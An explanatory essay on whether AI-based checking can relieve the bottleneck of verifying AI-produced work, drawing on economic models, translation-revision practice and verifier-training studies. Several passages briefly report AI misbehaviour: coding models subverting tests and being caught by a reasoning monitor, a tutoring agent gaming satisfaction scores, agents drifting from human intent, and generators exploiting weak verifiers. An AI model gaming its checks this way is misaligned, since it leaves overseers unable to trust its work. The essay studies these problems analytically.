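# Can AI Verifiers Remove the Verification Bottleneck?

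## What it means for checking to limit output

Verification means finding out whether work is correct or serves its purpose. It has always taken part of the time people spend on software, mathematics, science and paperwork. AI systems have made it more noticeable because they now produce code, proofs, research papers and hypotheses faster than people can check them. When checking cannot keep up, producing more adds little usable work. This is a verification bottleneck, and researchers disagree about how long it will last.

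Checking limited output in mathematics in 2026. OpenAI released more than 700 AI-written manuscripts on 372 families of problems while mathematicians were still working through a long one from the month before, on the equations of fluid flow. *Managing Verification Debt* (Celik and Al-Hashimi, 2026) notes that the new manuscripts had reached different stages of verification and that some later needed revision or withdrawal.

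### The terms, applied to a translated lease

Suppose a company is about to sign a lease written in Japanese and orders an English translation. The generator is the person or system that produces the work, here a translator or a translation program. The verifier is the person, program or AI model that accepts or rejects it. In the translation trade, the verifier is usually a second translator, called the reviser. ISO's *Translation services* (2015), the international standard for the trade, defines revision as comparing the translation with the original to check that it suits the agreed purpose. It requires a reviser to have every competence a translator needs, plus experience in the subject. It uses "verification" only for a project manager's final confirmation that the job meets its specifications, a much narrower sense than the one in the debate about AI.

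A specification states exactly what requirements the work must meet. For a translated lease, a manager who wants the gist and a lawyer who needs a binding text would write different specifications, and the same translation could meet the manager's but fail the lawyer's.

The line between generator and verifier is not always clear. ATC, a British association of translation companies, reports a debate over whether a person who corrects machine output counts as the second reader the standard requires, or is still producing the translation, in which case someone else should check it.

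Ground truth is the set of facts or agreed answers against which someone can score the work or a verifier. For the lease, it might be a reading of each clause that two bilingual lawyers have agreed on. Without ground truth, nobody can tell whether a reviser is careful or lenient.

A false pass is when a verifier accepts wrong work, and a false rejection is when it rejects correct work. False rejections waste effort immediately, while a false pass often does no harm until someone relies on the work. UN Today, a magazine for United Nations staff, describes a human rights meeting in 2021 at which an expert asked why a country had introduced austerity measures during the pandemic. The national press outlet the expert was reading had mistranslated a phrase about public health restrictions, and finding and explaining the error took up much of the three-hour meeting.

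A verifier's true negative rate (TNR) is the share of wrong work it rejects, and its false negative rate (FNR) is the share of correct work it rejects. How far to trust an accepted item depends on both rates and on the base rate, which is the share of candidates that are correct before any checking. Suppose a verifier checks 1,000 translated leases, rejecting 80% of the wrong ones and 5% of the correct ones. If 900 are correct, it accepts 875, of which 20 (about 2%) are wrong. If only 100 are correct, the same verifier accepts 275, of which 180 (about 65%) are wrong.

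AI can raise or lower the base rate. Ma (2026) argues in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* that the expertise and time once needed to write a plausible paper served as a rough filter, which AI weakens by making such papers easy to generate. A better generator raises the base rate, which is mostly good. But human inspectors miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, so *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) concludes that verifying very accurate output can take more effort.

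### Four ways of checking

The company can check its lease by applying fixed rules, running tests on the translation, asking an expert, or signing and waiting to see what happens. The cost of each method depends on different factors.

**Fixed rules.** A program can confirm that every sum, date and clause number in the Japanese text reappears in the English one. The check takes a fraction of a second and gives the same result every time. The most developed form of rule-based checking is the proof assistant, a program such as Lean that checks every logical step of a proof written in a formal language. Some answers are also hard to compute but easy to confirm. Cook's *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* gives the example of finding the two prime factors of an enormous number, which can be practically impossible, although anyone with a computer can confirm a proposed pair in a split second.

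Where rules apply, nearly all the effort goes into putting the work into a form the rules cover and stating what it must satisfy. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) says that formalising a proof often takes more effort than writing it informally, though AI systems are improving quickly at the task, and that the specification may itself be wrong. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) limits exact tests to cases with rules fixed beforehand: games, formal mathematics, programs with a compiler and tests, and physical systems with a trusted simulator. Such tests can check the sums in a lease, but not whether "fair wear and tear" is the right English for a Japanese legal phrase.

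A test compares the work with known answers in particular cases. For the English translation of the lease, a bilingual lawyer could prepare twenty questions, such as when the rent is due and who repairs the roof, and take the answers from the original. Someone who has seen only the English version would then answer the same questions. Programmers similarly run code on inputs with known outputs. The questions need to be prepared only once, so each further translation takes little work to check. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives answer keys and test cases as ways of widening the gap between how hard a task is to do and how hard it is to check. However, a clause that no question covers stays unchecked. *LLM verification*, by the economist Cunningham (2025), accordingly lists whether code passes a specific test among the things that are easy to verify, and whether it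 fulfils a specification among those that are hard to verify.

When checking requires expert judgement, it costs the expert's hours times their wage, which can come close to the cost of production. The United Nations' *Rates for Contractual Translation, Editing and Text-processing* (2006) set $95 per thousand words for translating standard text that needed revision and $85 for revising it, so checking made up nearly half the bill. The American Translators Association's *Revision and its Kin* recommends charging for revision by the hour, because a good translation takes less time to revise than a poor one.

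Length is a bad guide to how many hours checking takes. Celik and Al-Hashimi observe that a brief answer may contain an assumption that takes days to investigate, while a long summary of familiar material may be easy to assess. On their account, the work depends on the novelty of the claim, the available evidence, the checker's expertise and the consequences of being wrong. For a scientific paper, Ma divides the work into finding the central claims, locating the evidence for each, recovering unstated assumptions, and checking that the evidence supports the claims. Every new reader who wants to be sure has to repeat these steps.

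Checkers may also lack the relevant expertise altogether. *Quick Build, Careful Check?* (2026), a study of AI use in hackathons (short software-building contests), found that participants could not reliably judge AI output in fields they did not understand. Checking also appeared to be among the steps teams were most likely to cut when time ran short.

Checking by an AI model that reads the lease and gives a verdict also counts as judgement, because no fixed rule determines the verdict. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) classes compilation and tests as deterministic checks and a second model's verdict as a probabilistic one. Such a model may cost far less per page than a reviser, but its error rate has to be measured.

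**Waiting for the outcome.** The company may sign the lease and learn three years later, in a dispute over the roof, what the repair clause meant. Feedback latency is the time until events show whether a piece of work was right. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) gives examples ranging from milliseconds, for an error that a compiler catches, to years, for a venture investment. Waiting for the outcome means accepting the delay and whatever damage an error does in the meantime, and hiring more revisers does not shorten the delay.

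Serious work usually gets a mixture of these checks, so calling it "checked" can leave unclear which ones were done. Zong and Zhang (2026), in *AI-Native Academia Should Build a Community Verification Layer*, arrange the checks on a research paper in eight levels, from a note on its relevance to successful use of the result, and identify the claim each level can support. For example, running a paper's code supports the claim that the code produces certain outputs, but testing whether the finding holds elsewhere takes a replication with new evidence.

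### Why relative speed decides the matter

Suppose a job takes 80 hours to produce and 20 hours to check. The table gives the hours after various improvements.

| Change | Production | Checking | Total | Checking's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 20 | 100 | 20% |
| Production ten times cheaper, checking unchanged | 8 | 20 | 28 | 71% |
| Production ten times cheaper, checking twice as cheap | 8 | 10 | 18 | 56% |
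| Both ten times cheaper | 8 | 2 | 10 | 20% |
| Production twice as cheap, checking ten times cheaper | 40 | 2 | 42 | 5% |

In the third row, checking takes half as much work as it did, but its share of the job has grown from a fifth to more than half. Swapping the two rates of improvement, as in the last row, reduces that share to about 5%. The share depends only on how fast checking improves relative to production.

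UN translation norms give a small example of how the share of time spent on checking can change. In December 2020 the General Assembly raised translators' daily norm from 5 pages to 5.8, citing new working methods and technologies. Staff challenged the change and lost in the United Nations Dispute Tribunal's *Ovcharenko et al. Kutner et al. v. Secretary-General of the United Nations* (2023). They submitted that a revised page counts as 0.42 of a translated one and that the UN had not changed the norm for revisers. On those figures, revision rose from about 30% to about 33% of the working time on a page, because translators were expected to work faster and revisers were not. IAMLADP's *Workload Standards and Actual Output Levels of Conference Services Staff* (1997), a survey of international organisations, records that the UN's Vienna office had raised its revisers' norm from 10 to 15 pages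 a day, and lists no change there for translators. If those translators kept to five pages a day, revision fell from a third of the time to a quarter. These are norms set by managers and may differ from the hours people really worked.

Checking can take up a growing share of the work without limiting output. Whether it becomes a bottleneck depends on who is available to check. In an office with four producers and one checker, each working 40 hours a week, the producers might together finish two jobs a week and the checker might be able to check two. If production becomes ten times faster and checking twice as fast, the producers finish twenty jobs a week but the checker can check only four, so sixteen join the queue each week. If production became another ten times faster, the office would still complete only four jobs a week. Ma states the general condition for science: filtering holds up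 only while the effort each check takes, multiplied by the number of items, stays within the community's capacity.

If the producers can also check, the office can finish much more work. It has 200 working hours a week and each job takes 18, so it could finish eleven jobs, with well over half of everyone's time going to checking. Much depends on whether the producers know enough to verify, which is why the standard's demands on revisers matter. An office that cannot move people into checking may be tempted to release queued work unread. Celik and Al-Hashimi use "verification debt" for the checking still outstanding when people build on claims that nobody has adequately examined.

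Checking limits output even when staff are perfectly flexible. If production took no staff time and a check still took 10 hours, the office could finish at most twenty jobs a week. This is an example of Amdahl's law: the part of a job that does not speed up limits the gain on the whole. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) uses the same algebra to model human effort in AI-assisted work. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), the economist Charles Jones applies a similar idea to whole economies. Computers can invert matrices very quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert. Jones argues that large gains in growth have to wait until automation has reached the vast majority of such weak links.

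How soon checking takes up most of a job depends on how much faster production improves than checking does. Jones and Tonetti (2026) estimate in *Past Automation and Future A.I* that in key sectors of the US economy, the productivity of capital at individual tasks has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than that of labour. If production gained on checking at 3% a year, checking would take about 47 years to grow from 20% of a job to half. If production became twice as fast each year relative to checking, this would take two years.

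### Three questions in "stable or temporary"

Someone who asks whether the verification bottleneck will last may be asking whether checking will get cheaper, whether it will remain the largest share of the cost, or whether people will have to do it. These questions can have different answers. In the office above, checking became cheaper and also became the largest cost. Both could be true even if AI verifiers did all the checking and the money was spent on computing time.

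People may likewise still be needed after checking stops being expensive. Zong and Zhang hold that accountable human involvement will remain necessary even if AI becomes a much stronger verifier, because people and institutions must take responsibility for what enters the scientific record. *Reliable AI Needs to Externalize Implicit Knowledge* (2026) also distinguishes correctness, which an AI system might establish, from accountability, which it argues requires a person who understands the content and accepts responsibility for its use. For the lease, a lawyer might spend an hour on it after an AI model has compared every clause, or could reread the whole text if unwilling to take responsibility for it based on the model's check alone. Every argument about the future of the bottleneck addresses one or more of these three questions, and answering one does not settle the others.

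Catalini and colleagues hold that the bottleneck will last, and that people's capacity to verify work will limit growth as machine work becomes abundant. Cunningham expects machine checking, already used for proofs and code, to spread to all other knowledge work as AI models get better at judging correctness. Liang holds that even with perfect checking, people would still have to say what they want, and that this work would be proportional to how much of a task is new.

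## The case that the bottleneck will last

Catalini and colleagues expect machine work to keep getting cheaper while human checking stays expensive or becomes more so. MIT Sloan's *In tomorrow's AI economy, what's the role of humans?* (2026), a press release about their paper, describes the time a person needs to check complex work as "fixed by biology". Their model compares the cost of having a machine do each task in the economy with the cost of having a person check the result. Because computing power lowers only the cost of doing the task, they predict that firms will release more and more work that nobody has checked.

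### Two costs and four zones

The cost of automating a task is:

c_A = H / (K_C × (A + K_IP))

H measures how much information the task requires, which the authors call entropy. They give business strategy as a high-entropy task because the right answer depends on many things that are costly to measure. K_C is computing power, A is public knowledge such as published research, and K_IP is a company's private knowledge, such as its logs of unusual cases. Doubling either computing power or the total stock of knowledge halves the cost, c_A. A firm automates the task when c_A falls below w, the wage of a person who could do it instead.

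The cost of having a person check the result is:

c_H = w × t_fb / S_nm

Here t_fb is feedback latency and S_nm is the checker's experience. The authors count both the hours spent reading and the burden of answering for the work for as long as an error could stay hidden, so latency raises the cost. Experience lowers it because an expert can often foresee the outcome without waiting for it. The firm pays for a check only if c_H is below B, the most it will spend on checking that task.

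The two cut-offs, w and B, sort every task into one of four zones. The last column of the table gives made-up numbers for an economy with 100 tasks.

| Zone | Cheap enough to automate (c_A below w) | Cheap enough for people to check (c_H below B) | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Industrial Zone | Yes | Yes | 20 |
| Runaway Risk Zone | Yes | No | 30 |
| Human Manual or Artisan Zone | No | Yes | 25 |
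| Pure Tacit Zone | No | No | 25 |

Of the 100 tasks, machines can do 50 for less than the wage, and firms can afford to have people check 45. The difference, 5% of all tasks, is the "measurability gap". Twenty tasks meet both conditions, so the "verifiable share" is 20%. The paper's harm calculation counts this share only among the 50 automated tasks, which makes it 20 out of 50, or 40%.

In this example the gap understates the risk. Agents can do 30 tasks that nobody can afford to check, but subtracting the 25 artisan tasks leaves a gap of only 5. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge this problem but use the gap anyway because it converges with the number of unchecked tasks as automation reaches every task and no artisan tasks remain to subtract.

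Firms have a reason to use agents in the Runaway Risk Zone because they keep the savings while other people bear much of the damage from hidden errors. The authors call this damage the "Trojan Horse" externality. One example is a tutoring program that raises students' satisfaction scores by giving them the answers. The authors calculate the damage as (1 − τ) × (1 − s_v) × L_a, where τ is how closely agents do what people intend, s_v is the verifiable share and L_a is the amount of agent labour. With 1,000 units of agent labour, 40% of it verifiable and τ at 0.9, the damage is 60 units. If agent labour grows tenfold and nothing else changes, so does the damage. The authors fear a "Hollow Economy", in which measured output booms while less and less of it is useful to people.

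### A task that becomes too expensive to check

Suppose the task is drafting a supply contract whose faults usually take four years to emerge. Let H be 2,000, total knowledge 10 and computing power 1, so that automating the task costs 200. That is more than the wage of 100, so a person does the drafting. Checking by someone with 5 units of experience costs 100 × 4 / 5 = 80, which is more than the checking budget of 50. Because automation and checking are both too expensive, the task starts in the Pure Tacit Zone.

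If computing power now grows fourfold, automation costs 50, half the wage, and the firm hands the drafting to an agent. The formula for the cost of human checking doesn't include computing power, so a check still costs 80, and the task moves into the Runaway Risk Zone.

The firm could make the task safe by raising its checking budget above 80. The authors want governments to push firms toward larger checking budgets by making them pay for the harm their agents do. The firm could instead look for a checker with more than 8 units of experience, who would bring the cost below 50 at the same wage.

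But experts usually charge more. If someone with four times the experience does the check in a quarter of the time but charges eight times the rate, the check costs twice as much. The authors call this "verification cost disease", and it occurs whenever wages rise faster than experience shortens the work. They expect firms to keep paying for such experts in fields where failure is costly to the firm, such as healthcare, finance and defence. Even there, they expect experts to check only samples, because agents produce too much to read in full.

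### How automation may erode human checking

Junior staff have traditionally learned to judge work by doing simpler versions of it. A trainee lawyer who drafts contracts finds out which clauses cause trouble. If agents take over the drafting, firms need fewer trainees, and fewer people gain the experience to check contracts later. Catalini and colleagues call this the Missing Junior Loop.

In the simplest version of their model, people gain experience from routine work and simulated practice, and lose a fixed fraction of it each year. If they spend 40% of their time on routine work and 10% on practice, and lose 10% of their experience a year, their experience settles at (0.4 + 0.1) / 0.1 = 5 units, the level in the contract example. If automation then cuts routine work to 10% of their time, experience falls towards 2 units and the cost of checking the contract rises from 80 towards 200. Half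 of the loss in experience occurs within about seven years. People could prevent it by increasing simulated practice to 40% of their time. The authors want firms and governments to fund this practice through what they call flight simulators for work.

Some evidence suggests that the loop has begun. The authors cite Brynjolfsson and colleagues' finding of a 16% relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. The decline was concentrated where AI mostly replaces work instead of assisting with it. "The ladder is breaking," Catalini told Murray in *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify its outputs*. These figures measure employment, though, and nobody yet knows how well this generation will check work in ten years.

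The size of the predicted loss also depends on the doubtful assumption that people learn nothing from checking, because the formula leaves out time spent on it. Yet the authors advise companies to train juniors by rotating them through supervised checking. An hour of checking might instead teach people half as much as an hour of drafting. If people in the example spend the other half of their time checking, and move into checking when agents take over routine work, their experience would then fall by 20%, compared with 60% in the original calculation.

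The other process the authors describe affects people who are already experts. When a senior lawyer corrects an agent's contract, the correction records what was wrong and how to fix it, and a company can train its next agent on that record. Experts who check machine work therefore help to automate their own field, which the authors call the Codifier's Curse. In the model, time spent checking adds to the stock of knowledge, which lowers the cost of automation. If several years of corrections raised that stock from 10 to 20, the cost of automating the contract would halve with no increase in computing power.

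Experts as a group might gain by refusing to supply such data. But few have unique skills, so an expert who refuses will probably lose the fee to a competitor. Catalini and colleagues therefore expect the process to continue even if everyone involved understands where it leads.

### When an AI model does the checking

A firm that can't afford a human checker may use an AI verifier, and the paper includes this option. The cost of checking becomes the lower of the human cost and the AI cost:

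min{c_H, ξ / K_C}

The symbol ξ stands for how much computing a check needs. We assume it is 160 for the supply contract. The table shows what happens when computing power grows fourfold.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to automate (must be below 100) | 200 | 50 |
| Cost of a human check (must be below 50) | 80 | 80 |
| Cost of an AI check (must be below 50) | 160 | 40 |
| Zone if only human checks count | Pure Tacit | Runaway Risk |
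| Zone if AI checks count | Pure Tacit | Safe Industrial |

With AI checks included, the contract passes as verified, but Catalini and colleagues regard this as false confidence. A verifier that has a similar design to the generator and learned from similar data will tend to accept the same plausible mistakes. They represent this with a correlation penalty, κ_corr, which they assume is much greater than 1. In their model, agents drift away from what people intend, faster when the measurability gap is larger, and replacing human checks with AI checks multiplies the speed of this drift by κ_corr. The firm's records then show more verified work while the agents become less reliable.

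### What the conclusion depends on

Without the correlation penalty, the bottleneck in this model is temporary. Automating the supply contract becomes worthwhile once computing power passes 2, and an AI check becomes affordable once computing power passes 3.2. If computing power doubled every year, the contract would be in the Runaway Risk Zone for about eight months. As computing power grows, the cost of an AI check eventually falls below any fixed budget, and the measurability gap closes for every task.

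The case for a lasting bottleneck therefore has to assume either that only checks by people count or that AI verifiers share so many errors with generators that their checks are worth little. The core of the paper's model makes the first assumption, and its discussion of AI verifiers makes the second. The paper tests neither, and it contains no estimate of κ_corr and no measured cost of checking for any real task. It cites Google's DORA reports, which associate greater use of AI with less stable software delivery. That association is consistent with a current shortage of checking, but it is little evidence of how long the shortage will last.

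Their evidence about shared errors is indirect. They cite research showing that neural networks are overconfident on unfamiliar data, and that models deteriorate when trained repeatedly on the output of other models. *Theory Slop*, a critical Substack post drafted with AI assistance, objects that training on a model's output differs from checking it. The objection is sound, because a model whose output makes bad training data may still detect errors in a contract.

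Another of the paper's examples supports the opposite conclusion. In an experiment by Baker and colleagues, coding models learned to subvert tests instead of fixing the code. The researchers could see this because an AI verifier, a second model monitoring the coding models' reasoning, caught what the tests missed. The paper also advises companies to verify with models from different lineages, because this reduces shared errors. If it does, κ_corr depends partly on which verifier a company chooses, and researchers can estimate κ_corr by experimenting on pairs of models.

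The penalty also measures an AI check against a human one, although in the Runaway Risk Zone the usual alternative is no check at all. Suppose an agent drafts 1,000 contracts and 100 are wrong. A verifier whose errors are unrelated to the agent's might reject 80 of the wrong ones, while one that shares most of the agent's blind spots might reject only 30. The second verifier would let 70 through, but without any check all 100 would go through. It does harm if the firm trusts it too much, for example by releasing twice as many contracts, so that 140 wrong ones reach customers. A firm could guard against this by testing the verifier on contracts with known faults.

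The equation for drift has a related ambiguity. It multiplies the penalty by the measurability gap, but it is unclear whether AI checks count towards closing that gap. If they do, the gap can fall to zero, and then even an enormous penalty has no effect. The paper's result requires a gap based on human checks alone. On that reading, AI checks never reduce drift, however accurate they are.

The Codifier's Curse is hard to reconcile with a lasting need for human checkers. A lawyer's corrections show which contracts were wrong and why, which is what a company needs to train a verifier. Catalini and colleagues recognise this elsewhere in the paper, where they urge firms to collect rejected drafts, near misses and failure logs because such records make checking cheaper and teach systems what to reject. They also list specialist validators among the first workers automation will displace.

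Part of the argument is true by definition. Once a machine can perform a check, such as running a unit test, that check counts as execution in the model. Human verification then includes only what machines can't yet check, so it always appears to resist automation. It could shrink to almost nothing without contradicting the model.

The argument about wages has a different problem. If more experienced checkers cost more per check, as in verification cost disease, then losing experience should make checking cheaper, but under the Missing Junior Loop it makes checking more expensive. Both could hold if a shortage of experts raises wages at every level of experience. This is plausible, but the authors take the wage as given in their core model and leave a full treatment of expert scarcity to a later version. The formula also has no term for accuracy. It includes experience only as something that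 makes checking faster, so it can't explain why a firm would pay for an expert when a novice could do the same check for less.

Finally, Catalini and colleagues describe a stricter limit on growth than their equations impose. They write that even if AI automated 99% of execution, the remaining 1% of human oversight would hold back growth. In the office example, human time set a fixed ceiling because every job needed 10 hours of checking. But their equations combine human and machine work with a Cobb-Douglas function, a standard formula in which more of one input can partly make up for a shortage of the other. If the two have equal weight, quadrupling verified machine work doubles effective labour even when human checking time stays the same, and effective labour can keep growing this way indefinitely. They say they chose the formula because it is easy to work with.

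Growth can still go wrong in their model because the damage from unverified work rises in proportion to the number of agents, while useful output rises more slowly. Eventually, each additional agent does more harm than good. How soon this happens depends on how much harm an average piece of unverified work does, which the paper doesn't estimate either.

### Criticism and response

Little criticism of the paper has been published, and some of it is more about the writing than the argument. In *Import AI 447*, an issue of his newsletter on AI research, Clark summarized the paper largely sympathetically and agreed that societies should invest in verification. But he wondered whether it was "theory slop", because parts of it read to him like AI-generated text and the economic theory seemed to be there more for show than to support the argument. He added that there was no real way to know.

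The Substack post took its title from that remark. Its main objection is that Catalini and colleagues imagine AI capable enough to take over most expert work but still in need of human checkers. The writer argues that a system with the judgement they describe could check itself. Catalini and colleagues can partly answer this, because they are concerned with delegation as well as ability, and a very capable agent may pursue a different goal from its owner's. In that case, a more capable verifier would help only if people had grounds to trust it, so the bottleneck would be establishing that trust rather than reading every piece of work.

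The post also disputes the claim that firms gain by releasing unverified work, because lawyers, doctors and engineers sign off on what they deliver and can lose their licences over it. The paper already predicts that firms will pay for expert checks where liability is high and skip them where it is low, which weakens the objection. The writer also faults the paper for not citing Kremer's 1993 O-ring theory, in which one failed component can destroy the value of a whole product. Citing it would have improved the paper's account of its origins, but the omission does not make the model wrong. The writer accepts that the paper's core economic claim, that verification is the binding constraint, may be worth taking seriously.

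Restrepo (2025) presents a rival model that poses a more substantial challenge. He defines artificial general intelligence as making it feasible to perform all economically valuable work with computing power. Computers eventually take over every task essential to growth, output then grows with computing power, and labour's share of income falls towards zero. Catalini and colleagues reply that he counts machine output as valuable whether or not anyone has verified it. But if checking is itself economically valuable work, his definition already covers it, and computers will do the checking too. The two models differ mainly over whether machines can do trustworthy verification, and in both the answer is an assumption.

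The paper's core model and conclusions do not appear to have changed in response. In June 2026 MIT Sloan still described the study as a working paper, and Catalini's research group lists no revised version. The closest thing to a reply is Farsight's *The Slopconomy and its Alternatives*, an interview in which Catalini answered several doubts about the argument. When asked whether checking tools would themselves need checking, he agreed that they create new risks. He said better monitoring, records of past failures and rules that make firms pay for risk could turn verification into a "finite, economic, and technological" problem.

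When the interviewer also asked whether the argument applies beyond software, Catalini replied that a field where quality seems hard to measure today may be "one telemetry stack away" from becoming measurable, meaning it lacks only the right instruments and data. He made partial exceptions for frontier research, work that depends on social agreement, such as politics, and deciding what is worth doing. He expected machines to match people at handling unforeseen situations within a decade, and people to improve their own abilities with AI in the meantime. A limit "fixed by biology" would suggest a much longer-lasting human advantage.

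## The case that the bottleneck is temporary

In the model of Catalini and colleagues, the gap between what machines do and what people can afford to check closes once AI checks count as verification and AI checkers make few of the same errors as the generator. People who expect the bottleneck to be temporary think both conditions can hold. They note that many tasks are easier to check than to do. Where checking is hard, people can often make it easier by preparing answers or tests beforehand. Checking is itself a task, so developers can train models to do it, much as they train them to write code. The cost of checking should then fall along with the cost of other work.

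That conclusion goes a little further than the premises support. In the office example, checking became twice as fast, but the queue still grew because production became ten times faster. The bottleneck is temporary only if checking improves about as fast as production, or at least comes to take so little effort that nobody minds doing it.

No single writer has set out the whole argument. Jason Wei, an AI researcher, supplied the first two premises, and several research groups have tested the third. Cunningham expects machine checking to spread to all knowledge work, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said something close to the conclusion.

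### Asymmetry and verifier's law

Wei uses "asymmetry of verification" to describe the gap between how hard a task is to do and how hard it is to check. A sudoku takes many trials to solve but only moments to check. Building a website like Instagram takes a team of engineers years, but he says any layperson can quickly tell whether it works. A layperson can tell that the photos load, but not whether the passwords are safe. Some tasks, such as adding two 900-digit numbers, take about as much effort to check as to do. Others are harder to check than to do. Confirming every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it, and testing a new diet takes years even though proposing it takes one sentence.

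From this he derives "verifier's law": how easily people can train AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He adds that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. Verifiability matters because reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its many attempts and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. Fast and accurate scores let the model learn from more attempts.

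Wei lists five properties that make a task verifiable in this sense. One of his examples, finding the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven hexagons of a fixed size, has all five. Google's AlphaEvolve, a system that generates candidate solutions and keeps the best, has worked on this problem. The table compares the hexagon problem with the diet.

| Property | Packing eleven hexagons | A new diet |
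|---|---|---|
| Everyone agrees what a good solution is | Yes, smaller is better | Partly, since people want different things from a diet |
| Checking one solution takes seconds | Yes | No, it takes years |
| Many solutions can go through checking at once | Yes | Only with a group of volunteers for each diet |
| The check closely tracks real quality | Yes | No, because people differ and don't stick to diets |
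| It is easy to rank solutions | Yes, by size | Roughly, by average health |

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave a similar list in a passage that Willison (2025) quotes. He asks whether a model can practise the task, which means starting again, making many attempts efficiently, and getting a reward for good ones.

A task can have a correct answer and still fail these tests. Toner's *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026* gives the example of whether a certain chemical reaction will produce a certain substance. Finding the answer takes a laboratory experiment.

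### When preparation pays for itself

People can move a task up Wei's scale by preparing answer keys or tests in advance. Sometimes this helps only partly. A list of famous Dutch soccer players speeds up marking answers to "Name a Dutch soccer player", but someone still has to look up any name that isn't on it.

Preparation saves time overall only if people use the result often enough. Suppose a test suite takes 1,000 hours to write, a manual check takes 2 hours and an automated check takes 0.01 hours. Each automated check saves 1.99 hours, so the suite makes up for the time spent writing it after about 503 checks. For 10,000 checks, writing and running the suite takes 1,100 hours, compared with 20,000 hours by hand. For only 100 checks, it takes about five times as long as checking by hand.

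AI can lower the threshold by helping to write the suite. If writing it took 100 hours, 51 checks would save enough time to make up for that. Upkeep raises the threshold. If a fifth of the original suite needs rewriting every year, the first 100 or so checks each year only make up for the time spent rewriting.

Software easily passes the threshold because programmers rerun the same tests after every change. Invoices, exam scripts and leases on a standard form also pass easily. A company that negotiates one merger or commissions one novel would never save enough time to justify 1,000 hours of preparation, although it could borrow general tools, such as a program that compares dates and sums. A single unsolved scientific problem can pass if AI proposes 10,000 candidate solutions, because an automatic scorer is then used 10,000 times. This is why a scorer for a single puzzle can be worth building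 for AlphaEvolve.

The calculation also assumes that the automated check is as good as the manual one. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) cites a finding that, on a set of real programming problems called SWE-bench, the software's maintainers would reject almost half of the submissions that automatic graders accept. If someone still has to spend an hour reading each item after the tests have run, the test suite in the example needs about 1,011 checks to break even.

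### Training a model to check

A test suite covers one program, but a trained verifier can cover a whole kind of task, which spreads the cost of preparation over many more checks. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, trained small language models to check solutions to maths problems. Each round of training had five steps:

1. The model attempted 128 problems, eight times each.
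2. A simple program compared each final answer with the known answer and labelled the solution right or wrong.
3. The researchers' software threw out garbled solutions and any problem the model had never solved. From the rest it chose examples from varied problems, half of them right and half wrong.
4. The model read each problem with its solution and gave a verdict, earning a reward if the verdict matched the label.
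5. The training adjusted the model to make the rewarded verdicts more likely.

The equal split in the third step matters. If 90% of the examples were wrong, a model could score 90% by rejecting everything.

After 1,000 steps, the researchers tested the models on solutions written by a different model. They also tested copies they had trained only to solve problems. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts.

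| Model size | Before training | After training to solve | After training to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 45.6 | 46.0 | 62.3 |
| 3 billion | 59.8 | 55.2 | 65.7 |
| 7 billion | 64.5 | 68.8 | 69.5 |

All three models got better at checking when trained to do it, which supports the third premise. Chen and colleagues also conclude that learning to solve problems does not make a model better at checking them. The results for the two smaller models fit that conclusion, but the largest model gained almost as much from learning to solve as from learning to check. The experiment doesn't show whether checking improves by itself in much larger models. Even the best score in the experiment, about 70%, would be poor for a verifier that people had to rely on.

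They also found that models trained only to check solutions became about as good at solving problems as models trained to solve them. Training better verifiers may therefore also produce better generators, so the forecast that checking will catch up may not hold.

This recipe needs an answer key. Where none exists, the labels have to come from somewhere else:

- **Experts.** *ProofVerifier* (2026) describes an earlier verifier that learned from about 3,000 mathematical proofs, all labelled by people.
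- **Preferences.** For conversation, people choose the better of two replies, and developers train a "reward model" to predict their choices.
- **Planted errors.** A developer can damage correct work on purpose, and then knows where the fault is. Real faults may look different.
- **Outcomes.** A company can keep records of which contracts led to disputes, if it is willing to wait.
- **Another AI model.** This is cheap, but *Reinforcing General Reasoning Without Verifiers* warns that the training then depends on how strong that model is and that the generator may learn to exploit its weaknesses.

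Each of these except the last relies on human judgement or on events. Training a verifier allows a limited amount of ground truth to be used for far more checks, but somebody has to provide that ground truth first.

Even answer keys give imperfect labels, because a solution can reach the right answer by bad reasoning. *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers* (2026) applied automatic checks to the steps of 46,836 school-level maths solutions whose final answers were correct. About 34% failed, mostly because of faulty arithmetic or inconsistent intermediate values, though the checking program may have wrongly rejected some of these. A verifier trained only on final answers would have accepted all 46,836.

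### Having an AI agent design the verifier

If building verifiers takes expert labour, that labour could become the new limit. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI could do this work. Theinspected verifier judges agents that do errands on websites, such as booking a table. It first writes a list of criteria from the request alone, so that the agent's behaviour can't influence them. It then finds the screenshots most relevant to each criterion and uses them to score the attempt on that criterion.

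The researchers measured quality by agreement with human labels on 140 attempts, using Cohen's kappa. Kappa is 0 when two judges agree only as often as they would by chance, and 1 when they always agree. If both judges accept half of all attempts, a kappa of 0.7 means they agree 85% of the time.

A human expert took three weeks and 32 experiments to raise the verifier's kappa from near zero to about 0.7. The researchers then deleted the expert's 2,000 lines of instructions and gave the job to an AI agent running on Claude Opus 4.6. The agent raised kappa to about 0.55 in roughly a day, 5% of the time the expert took. Rosset and colleagues call this 70% of the expert's quality, although 0.55 is nearer 80% of 0.7.

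The agent kept the expert's surrounding code and received the design principles the expert had worked out, but it still made cautious, incremental edits and missed the structural changes that had helped the expert most. When it started from the expert's finished version, it improved on the expert's best result. At that stage of AI progress, then, an agent could save most of the time spent refining a verifier but still needed a person for the main ideas. The agent and the expert both needed the 140 human labels to know whether a change had helped.

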